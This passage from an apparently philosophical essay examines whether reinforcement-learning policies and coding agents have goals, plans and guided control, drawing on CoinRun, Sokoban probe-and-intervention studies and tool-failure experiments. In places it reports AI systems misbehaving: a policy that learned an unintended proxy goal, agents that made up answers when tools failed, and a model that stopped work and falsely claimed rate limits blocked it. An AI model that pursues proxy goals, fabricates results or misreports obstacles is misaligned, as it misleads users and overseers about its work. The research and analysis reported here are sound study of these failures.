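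The results favour "keep moving right". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that the policy learned to "go to the end of the level". That is a fair summary of the test with the moved coin, but it suggests a destination, and the policy didn't stop when it reached one.

The policy's weights were fixed when training ended, so how it would act if the coin were moved was already determined, even though observers didn't yet know. The experiment that placed the coin randomly in 2% of levels produced new policies with new weights, so it shows how training shapes a policy's goal, but not what the first policy's goal was.

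Behaviour in new circumstances can also be misleading about a system's goal. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that tries to kill its targets but systematically only wounds them, so it behaves as if wounding were its goal. Bedau objects more generally that, on such accounts, a defective system would count as directed to the wrong goal, because it keeps returning to that state. Armstrong and colleagues show a CoinRun level in which the policy stays on the left, near some monsters, and never gets past them. This is better explained as a failure to go right than as a goal of staying put.

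Researchers therefore have to check that a low score isn't just incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of training methods that might prevent goal misgeneralization, sorts levels by whether they distinguish the intended goal from a suspected substitute. It counts a low score as misgeneralization only after checking that the policy still plays capably and is mostly pursuing the substitute.

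One of the study's tests is a game in which a mouse collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The substitute goal was hard to define, so the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying. In the levels used to tell the two goals apart, at most three chests were within reach, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably collecting too many.

### Looking inside the network

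If a system's behaviour doesn't determine which goal it has, perhaps something inside the system represents the goal. Tugby mentions this reply to Scheffler and its main difficulty, which is that simple goal-directed systems don't obviously represent anything.

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with a method that has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate might therefore show which goal the policy has.

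The team fed the critic 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was typically highest when the player was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the estimate reflected the policy's goal, the player should have stayed there or come back, but it kept going right.

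So the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they shared much of one network. The critic's estimate can count as evidence about the goal only if it affects behaviour, and the critic doesn't choose the moves. Shepherd also requires a plan-state to affect behaviour. To find one in the actor, researchers would have to identify a state that represents where the player is heading, change it, and see whether the player goes somewhere else. The actor may have no such state, since a policy can go right and jump over obstacles without representing a destination.

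### Whether there has to be one goal

It may be a mistake to look for a single goal. Langosco and colleagues say that other objectives might also explain what their policies did, and that one plausible substitute is enough for their purposes. The behaviour can also be untidy. In their version of the game with keys and chests, the policy usually gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

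Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again, usually with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects and ran each pair 100 times.

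They wanted to know whether each agent's choices fitted a single list of scores. On their model, an agent chooses object A over object B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and, for 89.73% of the rest, correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Training did not require such consistency, since the agents had only ever had one object to find.

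But the scores don't describe a single goal. An agent trained to reach a red cross tends to go for other crosses and, less strongly, for other red things. After a second round of training with a different object, it still favoured features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, such as the colour red, that feature gained value while the new shape gained less than it otherwise would have. There seems to be no good answer to whether such an agent's goal is "red cross" or "cross", and the list of scores is more informative than either label.

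The scores depend on the setting too. Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more in that setting.

Denying that there is one goal is less useful for CoinRun, because "keep moving right" already describes most of what the policy did. But this is a strange goal, because Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined a goal as a final condition, and moving right has none. It is more like an autopilot's heading mode, which keeps an aircraft pointing west without aiming for a particular place.

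### Guidance without a settled goal

A system can correct its course even when nobody can tell what its goal is. When a pit of lava lies in front of the player, the policy has to jump whether it is heading for the coin, for the wall or just to the right. The lava blocks the way, but we need the policy to explain the jump. On any of the three readings, this is purposive behaviour in Frankfurt's sense. People can also guide their movements without a destination, as when someone strolling along a beach steps round the rocks.

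We can say that the policy corrects for lava without knowing whether its goal is to reach the coin or only to move right. But we need to know the goal to say whether it fails to correct an error when it runs past a moved coin, because that is an error only if the policy is trying to reach the coin.

Frankfurt also requires that the corrections be the agent's own. The policy is a single network that maps the whole screen to one move, so even if we knew its goal, it would be hard to say what central system coordinates its parts.

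Control in Shepherd's sense is more sensitive to the goal, because it is measured against a particular plan. In the training levels, the policy would score the same whether the plan was to get the coin or to keep moving right, but in the test levels the scores differ. If the plan is to get the coin, the policy's success rate is 0.59, but a program that ignores the coin scores 0.56, so hardly any of that success is evidence of control. If the plan is to keep moving right, a level in which the policy runs past the coin and reaches the wall counts as a success. Anyone measuring control therefore has to choose a plan before counting successes, because the same run can raise the policy's score under one plan and lower it under the other.

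## A Sokoban-playing network, and whether a policy can contain a plan

The CoinRun policy's skill doesn't show that it has control in Shepherd's sense, because it may have no plan-state, a state that represents what the policy will do and helps cause the policy to do it. Two teams, with one member in common, have looked for plan-states in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and altered the states they found.

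### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can never leave it, and a box on the nearest target may block the only route for another box.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. Programs that plan usually have a model of their environment, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a search procedure that uses the model to compare sequences of actions. Guez and colleagues built neither into their network. Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning*, written for philosophers of mind, that a reinforcement learner may build a model of its environment but doesn't need one to choose actions. We therefore can't tell from the training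 method alone what the finished network contains.

The best-studied version has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board. Before every move, the network runs through these layers three times and updates its memory on each pass. The memory carries over from one move to the next, as in the robot hand.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, while a rival system with built-in simulated look-ahead solved 84%. The network's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, which was more than in training.

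Guez and colleagues proposed judging planning by its effects rather than by a particular mechanism. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute. To test the effect of time, they made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. During those steps, the board stayed the same but the network kept updating its memory. It then did about 5% better on levels of medium difficulty.

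They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. If only behaviour matters, the definition shouldn't exclude it. But Shepherd's definition might, because the network could make all the right moves without representing any of the later ones in advance.

### Reading out the moves to come

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own copy of the network to find out whether it plans or relies on complicated rules of thumb. On their account, a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts.

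The researchers used probes to look for plans in the network. A probe is a simple model trained to predict some fact from the activity inside a larger network, without changing that network. One probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, or "never" if that wouldn't happen again. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square.

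Such a probe takes the numbers that a layer's memory holds for one square and computes a score for each possible answer. Suppose there were only two numbers, 2 and 1, and two possible answers:

- score for "right" = 2 × first number − second number = 3
- score for "never" = 2 × second number − first number = 0

"Right" has the higher score, so that is the prediction. The real probes do the same with 32 numbers and five answers.

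A calculation this simple can't solve the puzzle, so if the probe predicts well, the information must already be in the memory in a fairly direct form. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the board instead of the memory, and these did far worse. When the team drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow.

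### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To show that a pattern in the memory helps to cause the moves, researchers have to perform an intervention, in which they change the pattern and see whether the moves change too.

In the two-number example, the formula for "never" multiplies the first number by −1 and the second by 2. Adding −1 and 2 to the memory changes it from (2, 1) to (1, 3). The score for "right" falls to −1, and the score for "never" rises to 5. The arithmetic guarantees that the probe's prediction will change, but the researchers don't know in advance whether the player will behave differently.

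Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The routes were for the player in some levels and for a box in others. At every step, the team added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for a direction at the start of the long route until the player or the box had taken it. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The team used 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, and compared the results with those from adding random patterns of similar size.

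| Layer changed | Player's route: probe's pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe's pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons, with wide variation between patterns, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to make it take the long route. The box routes in layer 3 are the most convincing case because random patterns hardly ever worked there. In the examples the team shows, the probe also decoded a different plan afterwards, although the team had set a direction on only one square of the long route.

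Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. They scored each probe by F1, which is 100 if the probe detects every true case and has no false positives. They then made the smallest change to the network's memory that would bring the probe's output for a chosen answer up to a set value, and counted how often the network acted in line with that answer.

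| What the probe predicts | F1 | Interventions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box shows why prediction isn't enough. It predicts fairly well, but changing what it reads hardly ever changes what the network does.

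Interventions on boxes often failed when they would have pushed a box against a wall it later had to leave. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also counted a case as a success if any of three alternative directions worked, which raised the success rate from 49.3% to 82.5%. But three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once about 87% of the time, so the higher rate isn't much more impressive than the lower one.

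The two teams seem to disagree about the player's route, which Bush and colleagues could nearly always change. The network probably relies on its plan for the player only when the player isn't pushing a box, which would explain the difference. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the player walked a long way before reaching any boxes.

When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. This looks like purposive behaviour in Frankfurt's sense, because the network's own processing corrected an error that the intervention had caused. However, the team had changed the network's memory only at the square where the box or player currently was. The rest of the memory may still have held the old plan, in which case the network had less to repair.

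### Extra steps before the first move

If the network builds its plan gradually, the plan should improve while the player stands still. Bush and colleagues held the player in place for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers, and the probes' predictions became more accurate over those passes. The network also began to benefit from extra steps at about the same stage of training as the probes began to detect plans.

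In the 2024 study, six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 lowered it slightly. The network could solve some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces the reward. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began within the first five steps of a level. When they made the player stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They then replaced individual cycles with the same number of steps standing still, and in at least 60% of levels the network went on to make the same moves as before for at least 30 steps.

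So the circling seems to delay a move that can't be undone. Training would favour this habit if it led to more solved levels, whether or not anything in the network represents a need for time, so the habit alone doesn't show that the network "wants time to think".

### How the network builds a route

The network's memory amounts to 96 maps of the board, 32 in each layer. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all of them and found that 59, which they call path channels, record where boxes or the player will go. In a path channel for boxes moving right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right, and researchers can read this from the map without a probe.

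To test the labels, the team erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, which lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Changing the values in the box channels changed the network's move as intended in 86.3% of cases. The team thinks the earlier probes did less well because they also drew on channels that merely correlate with the moves.

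The weights that connect the channels show how a plan comes about:

1. Some weights place short pieces of route beside the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Other weights extend each piece, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles put negative numbers into the channels. If a route runs into one, the same weights carry the negative number back along the route and erase its last few squares, so that another route can replace it.
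4. If a box still has two possible routes, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

The team tested the last step on a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Soon only one route remained active, but when the team removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

This is close to what Wu means by selection for action, because several routes are available and the network selects one. But as with the macaque's captured attention, competition between the options explains how the selection happens but doesn't establish whether the selection is the network's own.

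### Whether the network acts for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that there are several forms of agency and asks which of them artificial reinforcement learners can have. He argues that they meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, the most basic form, which he had earlier tied to learning how one output makes later rewards possible. He then argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search forward can do something more, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

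Forward search means working out what an action would lead to, what one could do next, and so on, before choosing. A chess program that does this may move its rook because it has predicted that the move will win a bishop. A policy without a model may make the same move only because similar moves in similar positions earned reward during training. In the first case, the predicted result helps explain the move, much as a person's reason for acting often includes what she expects to achieve.

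*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* challenges the idea that reinforcement learning is especially likely to produce agents. The post argues that there is no deep reason for calling trained policies "agents", and that the word leads people to expect internal planning. This is a fair warning, but it has less force against Butlin, who gives conditions for agency and doesn't rely on the word. On both views, deciding whether a particular policy acts for reasons requires looking at how it works.

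The Sokoban network has part of a model, because the weights that extend a route reflect where a push will take a box, and the negative numbers exclude moves into walls. It also searches, partly forwards and partly backwards from the targets. Searching backwards shouldn't disqualify it, since people often reason from what they want to what they must do first.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 paper, by some of the same people, treats the numbers in the path channels as something like values, because the network follows the path with the higher ones. But these numbers don't reflect the penalty for each step. The network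 usually picks shorter routes only because their two ends meet sooner, and the team used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

The network probably doesn't act for reasons if that requires comparing predicted outcomes, but there is a good case that it does if a predicted result only has to help determine the move. It pushes a box down because a route through the square below reaches a target, and a wall at the far end of that route could have made it push the box elsewhere. This conclusion would not extend to reinforcement-learning policies in general, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

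### The railway objection

Someone could accept all these experiments and still deny that the network has a plan. On a railway line, for example, every switch might already be set to send a train to a particular station. An observer could read the switches and predict the train's route many miles ahead, and resetting one would send the train somewhere else. The switches therefore pass a test much like the one Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024, which requires that researchers can extract the plan and that changing the internal state changes what happens. But the switches aren't the train's plan, because each one just diverts whatever arrives.

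The numbers in the path channels are somewhat like railway switches, since each determines what happens to a box if it reaches a certain square. Strong causal effects don't resolve the objection either. The channels with the highest success rate, 99.7%, hold only the next move, and a single move isn't much of a plan. Those channels are also close to the network's output, so changing them naturally changes what it does.

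A better reply is that the steps of the network's route depend on one another, unlike the railway switches. An obstacle at the far end of the route can change the numbers at the near end before any box has moved. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, separate channels store the second box's move until the first has passed. Brand's model of a plan includes this kind of ordering, and the targets from which routes grow backwards can serve as the plan's goals. So it is reasonable to say that the network uses the pattern as a plan.

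It is harder to say whose plan it is. If railway switches reset themselves because of a blocked tunnel ten miles ahead, we might say the signalling system was planning the route, but not that the train was. The path channels make up more than half of the network's memory and shape most of what it does, so they aren't peripheral. But Shepherd requires that they belong to an agent, and finding a plan in the network doesn't establish that the network is an agent.

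### How far its control extends

If the path channels count as a plan-state, the network's success rates can count as degrees of control, and its 99% on the easiest levels is a very high degree of control in a narrow set of circumstances. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their copy on boards of other sizes by replacing its output stage with probes and giving it levels from a different collection. It solved 45% of the levels within the limits of its training (221 of 486), but only 13% of those larger in both dimensions (64 of 484).

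They also built simple zigzag corridors, where the route is long but easy to work out. The network solved all of them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on larger ones, no matter how many extra steps it had. In the 2025 study, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend a route by 1.4. This kept longer routes stable in the network's memory, and it solved a 40-by-40 level. The network may therefore have failed on large boards partly because it couldn't hold a long enough plan.

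## A coding agent that repairs a failed test

The Sokoban network produces both its plan and its moves, but in a coding agent the language model only produces text, and a harness acts on that text. If the agent breaks a program and then repairs it, the correction may have come from the model, the harness or both.

### One run, step by step

Suppose an online shop's product page crashes whenever a product has no reviews. To get the average rating, a function divides the sum of the ratings by how many there are, and for these products that means dividing by zero. A user asks a coding agent to fix the page. The run might go like this:

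| Step | What the model outputs | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to read the file | Reads the file and adds its contents to the record |
| 2 | An edit that makes the function return 0 if there are no ratings | Changes the file |
| 3 | A request to run the tests | Starts the tests, loses its connection to the test database and starts them again. Adds the result to the record: one test expected "None" and got 0 |
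| 4 | A comment that the page shows "No reviews yet" when the average is "None", and an edit that returns "None" | Changes the file |
| 5 | A comment that another function rounds the average, which would fail for "None", and a second edit | Changes the file |
| 6 | A request to run the tests | Runs them and records that they all pass |
| 7 | A message to the user, with no request for a tool | Shows the message and ends the run |

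The agent makes a correction in each of steps 3, 4 and 5. In step 3, the harness follows a rule for dropped connections and restarts the tests without calling the model. In step 4, the model changes its first edit because of a test result. In step 5, the model reviews its own edit and finds a problem that no tool has reported.

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the record changes. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) write in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a tool failure reaches the model "only as text inside that history".

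The comment in step 4 may be a plan-state that anyone can read, but its wording alone doesn't establish that. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how such agents divide control, warns that a model's written reasons can be plausible without matching the computation behind its output. To show that the comment is a plan-state, researchers would have to change it and see whether the agent's edit changes too, as they did with the Sokoban network's memory.

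### When a tool result prompts the correction

Frankfurt first asks whether the behaviour is purposive. In step 4, the mistake in the first edit explains why the test failed, but not why the function now returns "None". To explain that, we have to mention the model. The repair therefore looks purposive, as long as the model would also have corrected other errors.

Researchers have tested this by deliberately breaking tools. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,106 tasks in which something went wrong with a tool, such as a service timing out or a field having a different name from the one in the documentation. Every task could still be solved. The best model solved 51.3% of the tasks and the worst 21.2%. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similarly wide range, with correct recovery in 19–68% of cases and a made-up answer in 6–26%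 of the runs with a fault.

After the first failed call, the models in Tian and colleagues' study called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases. How often a model did this was only weakly related to its accuracy. Trying again helps if a service was briefly down, but repeating the same request is useless if a field has been renamed.

To find out what the models lacked, the team took 200 of the tasks and gave five models a second chance after they failed. Telling a model what was wrong with the tool raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while giving it ten more rounds without an explanation raised accuracy by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 84% with the explanation and 52% with the extra rounds. So the models could usually carry out a repair once they knew what had gone wrong, but often couldn't diagnose the problem themselves. The crew of flight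 447 similarly never diagnosed their stall.

These figures don't measure how often coding agents repair failed tests. When a test fails, the tool that runs it has worked properly, and its message often includes the expected result. But the failure doesn't show what the agent should do next. Woo and colleagues classify a command that ends with an error code as ambiguous, because the agent may need to try another command, look somewhere else or report to the user.

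Their own experiments show that the same error can lead to different corrections depending on where it appears in the record. They wrote 60 scenarios with three kinds of error. The model could fix temporary failures by repeating the call and the second kind by changing a value, but it couldn't fix the third kind and should stop and tell the user. When the error was in the tool's result, where a harness normally puts it, five of the six models repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. When the team instead deleted the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's message, the same five models nearly always responded correctly to the errors they could fix.

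For Llama models, however, deleting the failed call made them less likely to stop after errors they couldn't fix. Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped after 95% of these errors, but after only 2% when a note with advice replaced the failed call. When the team kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

Recording a failure can make it more likely to recur, much as the thermostat wired to an air conditioner responds to an error by making it worse. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment by Gumaan on very small models, in which recording a failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54.

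Such corrections can be the model's own even if whoever arranges the record determines whether they happen. Similarly, a pilot may overlook a warning light but respond at once when a colleague reads the warning aloud, and her response is still hers. The experiments are better evidence that a model's readiness to correct errors can be narrow. Measuring a coding agent's control in Shepherd's sense therefore requires specifying how its harness reports errors, because the same model may do well with one format and badly with another.

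Frankfurt's second step is to ask whether the correction is the agent's own. The repair in step 4 combines the user's request, the test result and what the model has read about the product page. Buehler looks for this sort of integration, which a pupil reflex lacks, although it doesn't show that a language model has anything like the executive system. A model that repeated every failed call, whatever the cause, would be much closer to a reflex. The high rate of retries suggests that some models' corrections are partly like this, though some retries may have changed the details of the call. So we can't assume that a correction is guided just because the model produced it.

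This kind of correction also needs some sign that something is wrong. *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that a tool can return outdated or incorrect data that looks valid. In that case, the model has to notice the problem itself.

### When the model reviews its own work

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that much of this improvement came from outside help. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, and in some experiments they used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right.

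| Model and type of question | First answer | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, a model could change only wrong answers, so its accuracy couldn't fall. Without the key, GPT-3.5 spoiled more answers to the maths problems than it corrected. A process that does this isn't compensating for errors, so it fails Frankfurt's first step.

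In a coding agent, the tests serve much the same purpose as the answer key did in these experiments. If the agent stops once the tests pass, it won't break a working program with further changes. So if the tests check the right things, a model can be good at repairing code even if it is bad at reviewing its own reasoning.

Later work suggests that models sometimes leave their own errors alone even though they know enough to correct them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one version, the error was in the user's message. In the other, it was at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. The errors ranged from the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Tsui measured the difference as follows:

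blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, one model reached the right answer 55.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 36.3% of the time when the error was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. A model that corrected errors equally well in both places would have a blind spot of zero.

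The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models, which are not trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Since "Wait" adds no mathematical information, the models must often have already had the knowledge they needed to correct the error.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Most examples in the usual datasets contain no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while examples generated by reasoning models contain many. Further training on 5,306 such examples reduced one model's blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and several most often responded to a planted error with a word like "Wait".

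Tsui also compared the internal activity of two smaller models on the two versions of the task. Shifting a model's activity towards its state when the error was in the user's message made it correct more of the errors in its own reply. This is an intervention like the ones on the Sokoban network, and it shows that the model's internal record of who is speaking helps determine whether it corrects an error. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the activity in that direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

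Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, made a similar comparison for text in an agent's record. They planted a wrong claim in the model's own thoughts and asked the model to check its work. In other trials, they added an identical copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool result or a stored memory. Relabelling raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points and was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, each with only 30 problems.

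The label's effect varied by model. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own thoughts. It rejected the claim 60% of the time when a copy appeared as a user's message, but only about 3% of the time when the copy appeared as a calculator's result. Models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Chen and colleagues therefore say that relabelling leads models to point out errors but doesn't improve their final answers.

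In both studies, the researchers planted the errors and presented them as the models' own. Tsui recognises this and claims only that the speaker's role matters, not authorship. He also took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

If Frankfurt's downhill driver would correct the car's course only when a passenger shouted, we would hesitate to say she was guiding the car. A model that corrects its error only after someone else types "Wait" is in a similar position. A reasoning model that produces "Wait" on its own has a better claim to pass Frankfurt's first step.

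If it does pass, the second step is easier to pass here than for other corrections. In step 5 of the example, no tool reports the rounding problem and no rule in the harness requires a review. The model that made the mistake also finds it, using what it read earlier about another part of the program. One could still object that some small part of the network finds the mistake by itself, but nothing outside the model could be credited with finding it.

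### When the harness retries

Developers often write recovery rules into the harness. Woo and colleagues mention a component of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, that retries failed tools. They also mention a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance for reflecting on the failure. The plugin's rule triggers another attempt, but the model can decide what to change.

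In step 3 of the example, the rule alone restarts the tests. The dropped connection explains why the tests stopped, but not why they started again, so the behaviour passes Frankfurt's first step just as a thermostat's does. But the rule corrects only certain failures. If it reran the tests after a test failed because the function returned 0, the test would normally fail again. Retrying can also do harm. Woo and colleagues warn that a timeout doesn't prove that an operation failed, so a harness that repeats a payment after losing the connection might charge the customer twice.

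Restarting the tests doesn't qualify as guidance by the model under the second step. The harness needs only an error message and a rule to restart them, and the model may never receive any information about the failure of the first attempt. Unlike an airline pilot, who can watch the autopilot and intervene, the model isn't running while the harness retries, so it can do neither.

An experiment in *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) allows a direct comparison between a retry rule and another turn for the model. The agents worked in GitLab, where programmers store code and track problems. They had to read files, create a description of a problem, write a report, check the result and return a short final statement. In some runs, GitLab appeared to refuse requests for one or five seconds because it had received too many. In others, the agent received a forged message saying that the final check had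 taken place when it hadn't. The table shows how many runs GPT-4o mini completed in full.

| What the harness added | Too many requests (48 runs) | Forged check (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1 |
| One automatic retry | 46 | 3 |
| Another turn for the model, without advice | 46 | 23 |

The fixed rule did as well as the model when the problem was too many requests. Someone who saw only the score of 46 out of 48 couldn't tell whether the rule or the model had made the corrections. A high rate of error recovery is therefore poor evidence that a model guides its behaviour.

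The forged check distinguishes between the two. The agents had produced the right files in all 24 runs of each version, but most had not completed the required procedure. The retry rule never applied because there was no error message to trigger it. When given another turn, the model usually completed the missing steps.

Even so, the model didn't do this entirely by itself. If it tried to verify its work without up-to-date evidence, the harness detected that something was missing and offered another turn, and the model worked out what to do. The extra turn also can't explain every success. Across all the conditions, this version of the harness had 49 more full successes than the basic one, and in 14 of them the model never received the message offering another turn.

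The harness's message can also prevent a correction. In a larger experiment, Gupta compared a neutral message with advice that listed the unfinished steps and told the model to report that the task was incomplete if any step remained blocked. Across 216 matched pairs of runs, GPT-4o mini succeeded only with the neutral message in 20 pairs and only with the advice in 2. In each of those 20 pairs, after receiving the advice, the model stopped using tools and reported that it had sent too many requests, although it could have tried again within seconds. The instruction to report may have caused this, but Gupta couldn't rule out other parts of the advice.

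Stronger models need less help of this kind. In Gupta's later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable task that had a result, even without advice. But every version of those experiments had the harness's automatic recovery switched on, so the models may not have made all the corrections themselves.

### How much of the control is outside the model

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that this division of labour is typical of language-model agents. The title alludes to Descartes' separation of mind and body, but the paper makes no claim about minds. The "cut" is the boundary between a model trained to predict text and the engineered software that turns the text into action.

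According to the paper, the software harness holds much of an agent's control state. It determines which tools exist, what the model may do with them, how often to retry, what to keep in memory and when to stop. The model can consider these settings only if the harness writes them into the record. In a brain, by contrast, the systems that predict, choose actions and correct movements continually influence one another through dense connections. The paper concludes that an agent divided this way between model and harness is easy to inspect and restrict, but also sensitive to small changes in how the harness presents information.

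The experiments by Woo and colleagues support the claim about sensitivity, but it is less clear that control state outside the model counts against the model's agency. A teacher doesn't decide when the school day ends, and a bank clerk can't open the vault alone, but both act. Permissions and stopping rules mostly limit what the model can do. Unlike a retry rule, they don't by themselves produce corrections that compete with the model's own. In the example run, the harness sets many limits but makes only one correction.

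Training can also move the boundary between model and harness. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on long sequences of tool calls, so a model can learn when to retry or stop without a rule in the harness. If two products recover from a dropped connection, the harness may make the correction in one and the model in the other. Users may be unable to tell which did, because companies can sell the model and harness as a single product.

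### Whether the agent is the model and the harness together

A natural reply is that the agent consists of both the model and the harness, so we shouldn't have to choose between them. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes models as passive in the sense that they produce output only in response to input, while agents have a degree of autonomy. Without a harness, the model in the example couldn't run the tests or find out that one had failed. It also wouldn't have a record of its first attempt, so it might well suggest returning 0 again.

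Philosophers have made a similar case for people. On the "extended mind" view, a notebook that someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's mind. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* observes that language-model agents take this further, because their memory and part of the process that selects their actions lie outside the model, and these are more central to thinking than a notebook is.

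The reply is convincing as an account of purposive behaviour. The process that corrects the rating function runs from the edit to the test, then to the record and back to the model. This process would stop without the harness, so the whole system makes the repair, even though the model supplies its content.

But counting the harness as part of the agent doesn't turn every correction into guidance. The retry rule is then a mechanism inside the agent, like the one that adjusts a person's pupils. The restart in step 3 is still not guided, however broadly we define the agent. Steps 4 and 5 remain better candidates for guidance because the model draws on the whole record to make those corrections.

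It is also unclear how much to count as part of the agent. In Woo and colleagues' later experiments, the note that changed the models' behaviour came from the inference engine, separate software that runs the model and prepares its input. If everything that influences corrections belongs to the agent, then so do this engine, the tests and a user who types "it still crashes". We need a reason to include the record but leave out the user. One reason might be that the user has goals of her own and can act without the model, while the record can't do anything. That wouldn't settle whether to include the tests.

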